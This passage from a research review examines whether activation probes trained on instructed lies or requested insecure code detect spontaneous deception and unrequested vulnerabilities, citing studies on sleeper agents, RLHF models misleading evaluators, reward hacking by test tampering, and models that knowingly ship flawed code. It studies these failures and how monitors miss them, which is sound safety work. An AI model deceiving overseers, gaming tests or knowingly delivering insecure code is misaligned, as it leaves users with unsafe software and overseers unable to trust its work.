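They tried to use this by writing prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies. The probe that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 types for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test labels. The largest gain was on the questions about known facts, where a prompt telling the model to prefer a convenient answer to an accurate one raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

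Choosing a prompt in advance worked reasonably well on artificial data. Natarajan and colleagues generated a test set for each type of deception, and the probe with the matching prompt beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. They again told the model how to behave in these tests, though in different words. A request to imitate a hurried programmer might similarly produce a better probe for careless flaws than a request to hide a vulnerability. This is a guess, and testing it would require a set of spontaneous flaws.

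Testing a probe on more requested flaws would not replace testing it on spontaneous ones, as one of Jayabahu's experiments illustrates. The prompt gives Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the bit using only conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe could learn either one. In tests with one version of the system prompt, a probe trained on that version and a probe trained on a reference version were both 100 per cent accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

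The model's weights were identical in both cases, and only the system prompt used to train the probe differed. Similarly, probes trained with two different templates for requesting insecure code could both score perfectly on new examples of requested flaws but disagree almost completely about unrequested ones.

### Lying requires knowledge

The main weakness of the analogy is that a model can write insecure code without knowing it is insecure, whereas it can lie only by saying something it believes to be false. For example, it may never have represented the apostrophe in "I can't come" as a problem. The insider-trading result therefore gives some hope of detecting deliberate sabotage, but very little of detecting mistakes.

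Al Zami and colleagues studied models that sometimes deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question they can in fact answer. On Llama-3.3-70B, 78 such lies and 112 honest denials consisted of exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," so they differed only in whether the model knew the answer. Directions built from honest and deceptive role-play separated the lies from the honest denials no better than random directions might. A direction built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer separated them on two of the four models tested, and narrowly on a third.

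Whether code is insecure doesn't depend on what the model that wrote it knew, since two identical functions in the same program are equally open to attack. A probe can therefore, in principle, detect a flaw from the code alone, and the model reading the code need not be the one that wrote it. A lie detector may not be able to work from the text alone, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

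Software work also includes cases in between. A model might recognise that placeholders would be safer, paste the text in anyway because it is quicker, and not mention it. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark for deception in software development, uses a judge to separate deceptive answers from those where the model failed to recognise the problem. In one group of tasks, the judge classed 80 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's answers as deceptive and about 6 per cent as hallucinations or failures of capability. A security monitor has to catch flaws in both kinds of answer, including the hallucinations and capability failures that a deception probe should ignore.

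Insecure code is in one respect easier to label than deception, because a team can test the code by running it. To test the message function, for example, the team can send it the text about user 7 and count the new rows. By contrast, Smith, Chughtai (who helped build the probe described at the start) and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't label deception reliably without making claims about what a model believes and wants. They doubt, for instance, that a model playing a deceptive character on request is really trying to deceive anyone. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) add in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict.

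## Direct tests of transfer from induced to unprompted behaviour

Most of the deception experiments compared one kind of induced lie with another. Two studies tested whether probes for induced misbehaviour also detect misbehaviour that nobody requested or planted. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that a method that worked on a sleeper agent was close to useless on a model that wrote wrong programs after fairly ordinary training. Luikham found that a probe trained on instructed lies was nearly as accurate on spontaneous lies as one trained on spontaneous lies. Neither study examined vulnerable code.

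### Wrong programs that people approved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train the model on an automatic score that approximates them. Wen and colleagues suspected that a model trained this way could get better at persuading people without getting better at the task.

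For the programming part of the study, they used the open coding model DeepSeek-Coder-7B. They first fine-tuned it on reference solutions to APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They made this reward flawed on purpose, to imitate how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

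Ten students who knew Python then judged programs from before and after the reinforcement learning, with ten minutes for each. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the later programs, although the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 47.9 per cent of the later programs and 29.6 per cent of the earlier ones. The later programs were also harder to read. One of them passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests.

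Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with the two-text method that Anthropic had used on sleeper agents. They strengthened it by replacing the single direction with a small neural network. They also searched over layers, regularisation methods and learning-rate schedules, and reported the best AUROC. The method worked well on the sleeper agent, but on the RLHF model even the best setting was "not much better than random guessing".

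Picking the best setting after seeing the results favours the probe, which makes the failure more convincing. If the test had 125 correct and 125 wrong programs, a useless probe's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.037, and the best of 30 independent useless probes would typically reach about 0.57. A best score slightly above 0.5 would therefore be expected even with no signal.

### Reasons for the failure

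The comparison with the sleeper agent was uneven because the RLHF model wrote both correct and wrong programs in response to ordinary problems, with no trigger for a probe to detect. The drop from near-perfect to near-chance matches the earlier algebra for a probe that has learned only the trigger.

But the same drop would occur if the activations contained no information about the errors, as may happen when a small model fails a hard problem. Wen and colleagues mention no training data for their probe other than the two texts, and they don't report how well a probe does when trained on labelled programs from the same model. If such a probe reached 0.8, the drop would clearly be a failure of transfer, but a result of 0.5 would mean that the experiment provides no evidence about transfer.

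Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut off any problem description longer than 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30 per cent of the problems. This suggests that the model sometimes didn't know whether its program solved the problem, because it hadn't seen the full description.

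However, this bug is too small to explain the result on its own. Chandna and colleagues measured an accuracy of 35 per cent before the reinforcement learning, so about 65 per cent of programs were wrong. Suppose the same cut applied when Wen and colleagues tested the probe, and the model failed every problem it saw only in part. Those failures would be 30/65, or 46 per cent, of the wrong programs. If a probe ranked them at random and all the other wrong programs perfectly, its AUROC would be

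$$0.54 \times 1 + 0.46 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

A score near 0.5 means that the probe also failed on problems the model saw in full.

Chandna and colleagues mainly object that the training was too unrealistic to count as ordinary RLHF. In the question-answering half of the study, the stories were shortened so heavily that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they retrained one version with the full stories and a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and it no longer learned to score well while being wrong. They didn't retrain the programming model, but in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the programming effect. Wen and colleagues reply there that truncation is common in practice and that intention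 is a matter of degree. This dispute matters little for the question of transfer, since nobody asked for wrong programs or planted a trigger.

This case differs from insecure code in two other ways. The two training texts, about being a helpful AI, may mean very little to a model fine-tuned to turn contest problems into programs. The programs were also incorrect, with no evidence that any were vulnerable, and incorrect code is not necessarily insecure. A message function that uses placeholders but misspells the table's name is wrong but secure, while the version that pastes the message into the query works for most messages but is insecure.

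Yan and Yao found some evidence that models represent security and correctness separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, they computed a security direction and a correctness direction at each of the 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each of their five flaw types, the two directions had an average cosine between −0.16 and 0.08. A probe that can't detect incorrect programs might therefore still detect insecure ones.

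### Lies told under temptation

Luikham's experiment on Llama-3.1-70B includes a probe trained and tested on the spontaneous behaviour, a comparison that Wen and colleagues did not make. Each prompt describes a situation, states a fact and asks a question about it. For example, a delivery vehicle needed remote help, and the user asks whether it completed the delivery by itself. In the instructed set, the system prompt also tells the model to answer honestly or to deceive, by fabrication (stating something false) or by omission (leaving out something relevant).

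In the spontaneous set, Llama has an incentive to deceive instead of an instruction to. In one scenario, it compiles a factory's safety logs. A failed guard on a press has injured a worker, and reporting it will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Llama sometimes admits it and sometimes doesn't, and GPT-4.1 mini judges which answers are deceptive.

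Luikham trained logistic regression probes on each set and tested them on both. The table gives the results at layer 35 of 80, averaged over three random seeds. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on deceptive and honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, answer tokens | Instructed, answer tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 |
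| Spontaneous, answer tokens | Instructed, answer tokens | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, answer tokens | Spontaneous, answer tokens | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, answer tokens | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.530 | 0.604 |

The gap between 0.934 and 0.893 comes almost entirely from missed lies. The probe trained on spontaneous lies missed 9 per cent of them, and the probe trained on instructed lies missed 18 per cent. Both raised false alarms on about 4 per cent of honest answers.

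The score of 0.893 also depended on choices that a team without spontaneous examples could not have made. It comes from a probe trained at the last token of the prompt and applied to the answer, which was the best arrangement Luikham found for this direction of transfer. The score also varied widely by layer. With one seed, the same kind of probe scored exactly 0.500 at layers 20 and 25, 0.638 at layer 30 and 0.873 at layer 35. Tests on instructed data would not have revealed this, because probes trained and tested on instructed answers scored 1.000 at all four layers.

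Probes trained on instructed lies did much worse when they also had to classify the type of deception. They correctly classified 0.164 of the spontaneous fabrications and 0.393 of the omissions, compared with 0.333 for guessing among three classes. Probes trained on spontaneous lies got 0.925 and 0.771. The probes trained on instructed lies still correctly classified 0.995 of the honest answers, probably because they classified most answers as honest. They were trained on answer tokens, unlike the probe that scored 0.893, so token position may explain part of the failure. Still, a probe trained on flaws requested by CWE number may not be able to tell one type of spontaneous flaw from another.

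### Why transfer works better in one direction

Luikham also compared difference-in-means directions from the two sets. Over the answer tokens, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Two random vectors of this dimension would typically have a cosine of about 0.011, so the overlap is substantial, but more than half of each direction's squared length is orthogonal to the other.

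Luikham suggests two reasons why probes trained on spontaneous lies transfer better. Spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects them can easily detect more obvious lies. The judge's labels are also noisier than labels based on the instruction, which may have made the probe less likely to rely on features specific to one set of prompts.

A simpler explanation is that the instructed signal is larger. If $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages in the test data and $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the probe's direction, the earlier formula for AUROC becomes

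$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The cosine is the same whichever set supplies the training data, but $|\delta|$ depends on the test set. Take a cosine of 0.5, a spontaneous shift of 2.93 noise units and an instructed shift of 8.74. These lengths reproduce the observed AUROCs of 0.981 for spontaneous lies with their own probe and 0.999 for the spontaneous probe on instructed lies. In the other direction, the formula predicts

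$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.93 \times 0.5}{1.414}\right) = \Phi(1.04) \approx 0.85$$

The observed figure was 0.918, but for a probe from a different token position, so the match is only rough. It still shows that the asymmetry could arise even if neither kind of training produced a more general probe, because instructed lies may be an easier test.

Luikham labelled instructed answers by their prompts and spontaneous answers by the judge's verdict, which further complicates the comparison. When Luikham rated 120 answers by hand, the judge agreed 85 per cent of the time on fabrication and 82 per cent on omission. The spontaneous probe matched the judge more closely than Luikham's ratings did. This may be because the hand-rated sample deliberately included difficult cases, but the probe may also have learned some of the judge's biases. For example, the judge sometimes counted an answer as an omission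 because it left out a detail the user didn't need. A probe trained on instructed lies could not have learned this, so it would score lower against the judge's labels.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of labels can greatly affect monitors trained to detect reward hacking, in which a coding model tries to pass by tampering with the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. They labelled the same coding sessions in two ways. One label marks any attempt to cheat, while the other also requires the program to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained to find successful cheating did so with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.987. The same monitors scored only 0.133 to 0.650 at finding attempts, so some of them tended to rank attempts below honest work. Monitors trained on attempts scored 0.962 to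 0.998. Luikham could check for a similar effect by having one judge label both sets of answers.

The results also come from a single model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios for both sets. The sets' shared style and subject matter could make transfer easier than it would be from a template that requests flaws to the varied requests of real developers.

### What to expect for code

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. In Luikham's scenarios, the prompt contains the truth, so a model that says something false usually had the information to know it was false. Wen and colleagues' model, by contrast, may not have known that its programs were wrong. Together, the results suggest that a probe trained on requested vulnerabilities would catch a fair share of deliberate, unrequested sabotage but do little better than chance on careless flaws.

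Luikham's probes could hardly predict from the last prompt token whether the model was about to lie spontaneously, which is discouraging for monitors that aim to raise an alarm before any code exists. However, adding the spontaneous omission direction from that position raised the average omission score from 49.7 to 87.8 out of 100, so a direction can influence behaviour even when a probe at the same position predicts it badly. Results at this position may also differ between deception and code, and Sternfeld and colleagues test the same position on vulnerabilities.

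Whether code would show Luikham's asymmetry depends on how much the instruction and the flaw overlap. Return to an instruction with a shift of 4 and a flaw with a shift of 0.5, and consider an ideal probe that points along the flaw's direction. If the two shifts are perpendicular, this probe scores 0.64 on spontaneous flaws and the same 0.64 on requested ones, because it ignores the instruction. If their cosine is 0.5, its AUROC on requested flaws is

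$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + 0.25}{1.414 \times 0.5}\right) = \Phi(1.77) \approx 0.96$$

while a probe trained on requested flaws scores only 0.58 on spontaneous ones. A spontaneous probe's excellent score on requested flaws would thus show that the directions overlap. It would not show that the probe is good at detecting flaws.

Yan and Yao measured something close to this overlap, but with requests for safer code rather than for flaws. They added hints about avoiding a particular flaw to their prompts and kept the cases where the hint turned a vulnerable answer into a safe one. They compared the resulting shift in activations with their safety direction at the attention head that most affected the model's preference for safe code. The shift was several times larger than the ordinary variation between prompts, but its absolute cosine with the safety direction was below 0.02 for all five flaw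 types. If requests for flaws behave the same way, the perpendicular case is the realistic one, and a probe trained on them will transfer very badly.

This result is a little odd, because the code went from vulnerable to safe in every case they kept, so the shift should have included some movement along any direction that separates vulnerable code from safe code. The lack of such movement suggests that the safety direction at that one head did not track the security of the code on these prompts, which came from a different benchmark than the training pairs. The measurement is therefore weak evidence about how the instruction relates to the flaw.

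### The missing test on vulnerable code

A limited literature search found no experiment that trains a probe on requested or triggered vulnerabilities and tests it on unprompted ones. One may exist, but the closest studies from the search all leave out part of the comparison.

Some studies never train on induced flaws, so they can't show what a team loses by doing so. Wiryadi trains on human-written flaws and their repairs, and Sternfeld and colleagues train on spontaneous flaws. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes a separate probe for each type of vulnerability, trained on pairs of secure and vulnerable code.

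In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), Jiang and colleagues trained a monitor on activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned only on examples of reward hacking and the other on none. They tested it on versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent such examples. All of these versions had learned from deliberate examples of hacking, so this is a test of transfer from strongly induced to more weakly induced behaviour. The researchers also point out that the training labels record which version of the model produced the text, not whether a given answer was a hack.

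Yan and Yao already have the data for a direct test. They used their pairs with requested flaws only to study which attention heads affect the model's output. Training a probe on those pairs and testing it on the pairs from ordinary prompts would measure transfer from instructed to spontaneous insecurity, with the same model, flaw types and labelling analyser. The performance of their existing probes would provide the ceiling for transfer. All answers to a given task would need to stay on the same side of the train-test split, since both groups take their safe answers from the ordinary prompts.

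## Probes on vulnerabilities nobody asked for

Two studies have trained probes directly on spontaneous insecurity. Their scores show how much a flaw changes a model's activations without a request or trigger, which limits what a probe trained on requested flaws could achieve. Both studies needed unrequested flaws, which current models still produce.

### How often models write flaws unprompted

In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave six recent open models 173 programming tasks and tested whether each answer worked and whether it resisted a particular attack. On the CWEval benchmark, 13.2 to 35.6 per cent of the working programs failed the security test, depending on the model. On SecCodeBench, which also runs the code, the range was 42.6 to 61.3 per cent.

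*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of each of seven model families. Each model answered each of CWEval's 119 tasks 100 times. The tasks involve risky operations but never mention security. In every family, the newest generation wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest, but still sometimes wrote code that worked but was insecure. The newest OpenAI and Google models did worse than their predecessors on some memory and integer flaws.

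These rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B seldom wrote code injection or unsafe deserialization flaws under the ordinary prompts in Yan and Yao's dataset. But when they gave the same model tasks from another benchmark, SecCodePLT, CodeQL flagged code injection in 51.0 per cent of its answers and unsafe deserialization in 64.7 per cent.

The choice of tasks can even reverse the ranking of languages. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that C had the highest rate of vulnerable code in most models. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), however, coding agents produced working, secure code for 27 to 30 per cent of the C, Python and JavaScript tasks, compared with 10 to 18 per cent for Java, Go and PHP. Almost all of the benchmark's C tasks concern memory safety, where the defence is usually a check next to the code being written. Agents rarely got a task right when security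 depended on a policy that the code doesn't show, such as which data a response may reveal.

Researchers can also raise the rate of working but insecure code by selecting tasks that have already produced it. For later experiments, Han and colleagues kept only tasks on which a model had written such code at least once in five attempts. On those tasks, 79.0 to 92.3 per cent of the answers were working but insecure.

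The figures are lower for ordinary files. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45 per cent of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that found a detectable flaw in 12.1 per cent of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub repositories. Some of the gap is because many files contain nothing risky, but the figure also depends on how flaws are detected. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that when SecurityEval's creators checked Copilot's answers to their benchmark, they found the target flaw in 18 per cent with CodeQL and in 74 per cent by hand.

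The rate of flawed programs matters for monitoring as well as for collecting data. Suppose a probe catches 70 per cent of flawed programs and wrongly flags 20 per cent of secure ones. About 15 per cent of its alarms are false if 61.3 per cent of programs are flawed, but 67 per cent are false if only 12.1 per cent of programs are flawed.

### A typo that removes a check

Sternfeld and colleagues got both secure and insecure answers to nearly the same request by making small changes to CWEval's prompts. They made 18 variants for each token in a prompt. Six changed one character, six changed three characters, and six replaced the token with a similar one. A typical prompt had 100 to 146 tokens, which gives roughly 1,800 to 2,600 variants. They ran the variants through three open coding models, CodeLlama (70B), DeepSeek-Coder (33B) and Qwen3-Coder (30B), and used CWEval's tests to label the answers.

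One task asks for a function that unpacks a tar archive, a file that bundles other files, into a given folder. An archive can contain an entry named `../../etc/passwd`, where each `..` means "one folder up", so a careless program will write that file outside the folder. Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a loop that checked where each entry would end up and refused any that would land outside the folder. The researchers then replaced the comma after "otherwise" with a V in the prompt's description of what to return on success or error. The model left out the loop, and its function unpacked every entry without checking. The typo had nothing to do with security, and the vulnerable function still works on archives without such entries.

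Even the secure version is only secure against the attack in the test. It accepts an entry if

```
os.path.commonprefix([abs_d, abs_t]) == abs_d
```

where `abs_d` is the folder and `abs_t` is the entry's destination. Python's `commonprefix` compares text one character at a time, so if the folder is `/srv/data`, an entry bound for `/srv/data-old` passes.

Some typos in the prompt led to safer code. When the researchers misspelled "user ID" in a task about building a web address, Qwen3-Coder added an input check that it had previously left out.

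The probes used the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the answer would both work and be secure. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and flaw type, using 80 per cent of the variants for training and the rest for testing. They chose one layer and one kind of probe for each model: logistic regression for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and a small neural network for Qwen3-Coder. The AUROC averaged about 0.70 for each model. Anthropic's probe had reached 99.3 per cent at the same position in a sleeper agent.

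Scores varied by flaw, and the table gives some of them. Sternfeld and colleagues divided the flaws into two groups of nine. In the first group, the program uses outside input without first checking or transforming it. In the second, it uses an unsafe default, and the fix is usually a single safer value, such as a longer key.

| Missing input handling | AUROC | Unsafe default | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
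| Command injection | 0.830 | Weak encryption (AES) | 0.761 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | Predictable salt | 0.698 |
| Path traversal (tar) | 0.749 | Weak encryption (RSA) | 0.684 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak encryption (DSA) | 0.584 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.753 | Mean of all nine | 0.674 |

Their explanation is that a missing check changes the structure of a function, which the model may determine before it starts writing, while a single value can be chosen when the model reaches that point in the code. The exceptions fit this explanation. AES, the most predictable unsafe default, takes several statements to fix, while XPath, the least predictable case of missing input handling, needs only a local edit.

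The input-handling flaw scores higher in 68 of the 81 possible pairs with one flaw from each group, and the researchers report a p-value of 0.009. That p-value is probably too low, because they seem to have grouped the flaws after seeing which ones scored well.

### What the early probes may have detected

These probes can't have learned a request for a flaw, because no prompt contained one. But the data has confounds of its own.

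The most obvious is whether the code works, since broken programs count as negatives along with vulnerable ones. Suppose that half the negatives are broken. A probe that detects broken programs perfectly but knows nothing about security would then have an AUROC of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

which is almost exactly the average for missing input handling. In some cells the share of broken programs is probably much higher. On the original C prompts, 15 per cent of CodeLlama's programs worked and 10 per cent were also secure, so 94 per cent of the negatives were simply broken.

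Sternfeld and colleagues also trained probes to predict only whether the code would work. These probes averaged 0.731 for input-handling flaws and 0.675 for unsafe defaults, close to the original figures. On the seven input-handling flaws with scores for both targets, the averages are 0.74 for "functional and secure" and 0.71 for "functional". Command injection has by far the largest gap, 0.830 against 0.713, and is the best sign here that the activations held information specifically about security.

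How much security and correctness overlap inside a model seems to depend on the model. Wendlinger and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 between the security and correctness directions in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.44 in a small DeepSeek-Coder model. A cleaner experiment would train a probe to separate secure from insecure programs using only programs that work. Sternfeld's team counted edits that changed security without changing whether the code worked, but trained no probes on those cases alone.

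A second problem is that all the variants of a task are almost identical, and some words matter much more than others. At certain positions, at least 70 per cent of the edits changed the outcome. The researchers describe their split as stratified but don't mention keeping all 18 edits to a token on the same side, so the probe may have been trained on several corruptions of a word and tested on others. It could then learn which words in this one prompt tend to change the outcome when corrupted.

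Here is how well that could work. Suppose a tenth of the positions are sensitive, and edits there change the outcome 70 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere. Then 61 per cent of the edits that change the outcome fall on sensitive positions, but only 3 per cent of the others do. A probe that detects nothing except damage to a sensitive word would have an AUROC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.609 - 0.034) \approx 0.79$$

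The percentages are invented, but the result is higher than the study's averages. A damaged word in this data acts somewhat like an accidental trigger. Testing each probe on positions left out of its training data would show how much this matters.

The scores also cover only flaws that a typo could add or remove, because the researchers trained a probe only if at least 10 per cent of the edits changed the label. This threshold is sensible, since one class would otherwise have been too small, but it excludes tasks on which a model writes the same flaw whatever the typo. If a model always pasted the text into the message function's query, the study would have no probe for that flaw, even though developers would most want to catch a flaw that consistent.

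Each model had 108 combinations of language and flaw type, and CWEval has 119 tasks, so nearly every probe was trained and tested on variants of a single task. An average of 0.70 under those conditions is weak evidence of how a probe would perform on a new task. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) also finds that the code already in a project affects the security of what an agent adds. In a real project, a probe at the end of the prompt could therefore predict a flaw by detecting similar flaws in the surrounding code.

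### Two answers to one prompt

Yan and Yao removed even the small differences between prompts by pairing safe and vulnerable answers to the same ordinary request. In the algebra, $a$ is 0 for both answers, and the prompt contributes equally to both. The difference between the average activations of the safe and vulnerable answers is then the flaw's shift $w$ plus the effect of any other differences between the programs.

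For Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression on the averaged answer tokens at the best layer classified 71 to 87 per cent of the validation answers correctly, depending on the flaw. The best layer was between 9 and 11 for path traversal, cross-site scripting (where a user's text runs as code in somebody else's browser), code injection and unsafe deserialization. It was the final layer for improper certificate validation, in which a program connects to a server without checking its identity.

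We can use the earlier model to convert between accuracy and AUROC. A probe's accuracy is $\Phi(|w|/2)$, where $|w|$ is the shift in noise units, if the two Gaussian classes are equally common and the threshold is midway between them. An accuracy of 71 per cent therefore implies a shift of about 1.11 noise units and an AUROC of 0.78, while 87 per cent implies a shift of 2.25 units and an AUROC of 0.94.

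If these figures are right, the shift of 0.5 in the earlier examples was too pessimistic for a probe that reads the code as the model writes it. A request would then do less harm. With an instruction of size 4 perpendicular to the flaw, training on requested flaws would cut the AUROC on spontaneous ones from 0.94 to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.25^2}{1.414 \times \sqrt{4^2 + 2.25^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.78) \approx 0.78$$

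for the stronger signal. For the weaker one, it would fall from 0.78 to 0.58, which is still most of the way to guessing.

Several things suggest the accuracies are too high. Yan and Yao trained each probe for 200 passes through the training set, kept the version that did best on the validation data, and then highlighted the layer that did best on the same data. Code injection had only 400 pairs, so its validation set contained about 160 answers and the standard error was around three percentage points. Choosing the best of many such scores could easily add a few points.

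They also don't say whether they kept all the answers to a task on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the probe may have learned what the safe answer to a particular task tends to look like. Testing on tasks used in training can be very misleading, as Han and colleagues found with ordinary pattern-matching rules. A language model wrote the rules from answers to half of their tasks. The rules caught 97.0 per cent of the flaws on those tasks and 7.0 per cent on the other half.

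CodeQL supplied the labels, and it may have left many vulnerable answers in the safe class. In the SecurityEval comparison, CodeQL did not flag about 82 per cent of the answers. Even if every answer it flagged was flawed, about two thirds of the unflagged answers were flawed too. Yan and Yao chose five flaws with validated CodeQL queries, so their labels should be much better, but a probe trained on them will still learn what CodeQL can detect.

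Even when two programs share a prompt, they usually differ by more than the flaw. GPT-4.1 sorted the pairs by how much their code differed, and for every flaw it classed fewer than 10 per cent as minimal edits. In one pair of programs that handle product reviews, the vulnerable version appends each review to a text file, while the safe version uses a database and a validated form. A probe could separate these two by recognising the database instead of the vulnerability.

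This is less damaging than an instruction in the training data, though, because developers won't normally ask the deployed model for a flaw. If Llama's safer answers really do tend to use databases, they will probably still do so when a developer uses the model, and the probe's shortcut will keep working to some extent. It would fail if the model or the kind of task changed.

Sternfeld's team suggested that a model makes some decisions only when it reaches them, and predicted that flaws that depend on a single choice would become easier to detect during writing. The results on individual attention heads fit this prediction. Certificate validation often depends on one argument, `verify=False`, and probes on 960 of the model's 1,024 heads reached at least 65 per cent accuracy on it, while no head reached that level for path traversal. However, the models and data were different from Sternfeld's,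 and `verify=False` is easy to spot once it has been written.

An accurate probe also may not show where to intervene. Yan and Yao switched off heads one at a time and found almost no correlation between a head's probe accuracy and its effect on the model's preference for safe code. When they tried to steer the model away from cross-site scripting, intervening at the heads with the most accurate probes lowered the rate of flagged code from 54.9 to 52.9 per cent, while intervening at the heads with the largest effects lowered it to 17.6 per cent.

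### Whether the model knows

Whether the model recognises a flaw may affect what a probe can find. Sandoval (2026), in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, describes models that write an SQL injection flaw and then, when asked whether the code is vulnerable, name the flaw, explain the danger and write the fix. Sandoval traces this to the last layer, where the pressure to write fluent, well-formatted code outweighs the signal that the code is risky. That signal appears in the early layers but has no effect in the middle ones. Adding a different correction vector to the activations for each type of flaw cut insecure answers by up to 74 per cent.

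Other measurements support the first half of this. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models reviewed vulnerable code and found 70 of 89 flaws, or 78.7 per cent. This rate counts only vulnerable programs, so a reviewer that called everything vulnerable would score 100 per cent. *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not accurately identify weaknesses in model-written code, so models have apparently become better at reviewing.

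*SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, compares models' scores on questions about secure coding with how often they write code that works and is secure. The gap is 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench, which asks for complete web backends. Broken code counts as a failure, so the BaxBench gap partly reflects how hard it is to write a working backend.

A model's ability to explain a flaw afterwards is weak evidence that it noticed the flaw while writing the code, because the question "Does this code have a vulnerability?" directs its attention to security and the original task didn't. The early-layer signal can also be explained without assuming that the model recognized the flaw. A model has to represent the text it is processing, and a query built by joining strings is different text from one with placeholders. A probe could detect that difference whether or not the model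 connected it with danger.

Wendlinger and colleagues claim that models are often aware of security flaws as they write them. They built a security direction by showing a model a secure and an insecure snippet and recording its activations as it chose one. They then measured how closely each token of generated code aligned with the direction. In their example, the insecure tokens in a password function that used the outdated MD5 algorithm had strongly negative values. This shows that the direction responds to MD5, but the reason may be that MD5 is a familiar sign of old code.

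Security reminders are another test, because a model that stops writing flaws after a general reminder must already have been able to avoid them. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a security prompt substantially raised the share of safe code from commercial models. In *Broken by Default*, a security prompt helped by only 4 percentage points on average and had no measurable effect on memory allocation in C. According to that paper, most C code on the internet doesn't guard allocation-size calculations against overflow, so models have learned the unguarded version as normal.

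The best evidence on whether models notice the vulnerabilities they write comes from models that reason in writing before they answer. Han and colleagues read the reasoning from 187 runs that had ended in working but insecure code. In 72 per cent, the model had identified the potential vulnerability and delivered the flawed code anyway. Sometimes it decided against a fix on the grounds that the prompt hadn't asked for one or that another part of the system should deal with the problem. In other cases it attempted a fix but left a gap, for instance by blocking requests to private network addresses while still following redirects that could lead to them. In the remaining 28 per cent, the model considered unrelated risks and missed the flaw.

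The 72 per cent figure almost certainly doesn't apply to ordinary requests. Unlike most developers' requests, the system prompt told the two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, that their code would run in production under strict security requirements and that they should reread it and fix any weaknesses. The tasks had also been screened to keep only those that had already produced insecure code.

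Without that prompt, security came up in far fewer runs. Han and colleagues searched the reasoning for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab". The share of insecure CWEval programs whose reasoning contained such a word ranged from 16.7 per cent for two of the six models to 66.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and was 22.6 per cent for Qwen3.6.

Keywords are a crude measure because a model can discuss security and miss the actual flaw, or identify the flaw without using either word. In one run, Qwen3.6 had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. It reasoned that `#` and `?` would make the prefix invalid, but then wrote a check that rejected only slashes and empty text. It reread this draft and concluded that it was fine. A user who enters `evil.com#` can send the request to `evil.com`, because everything after the `#` stops being part of the server's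 name.

### Noticed and unnoticed flaws

These findings suggest dividing spontaneous flaws by what the model represents as it writes the code. The table shows what a probe could detect in each case.

| Kind of flaw | While writing | When asked later | What a probe on the writing model could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The model represents the danger | It can explain the flaw | The danger, or a decision to leave it |
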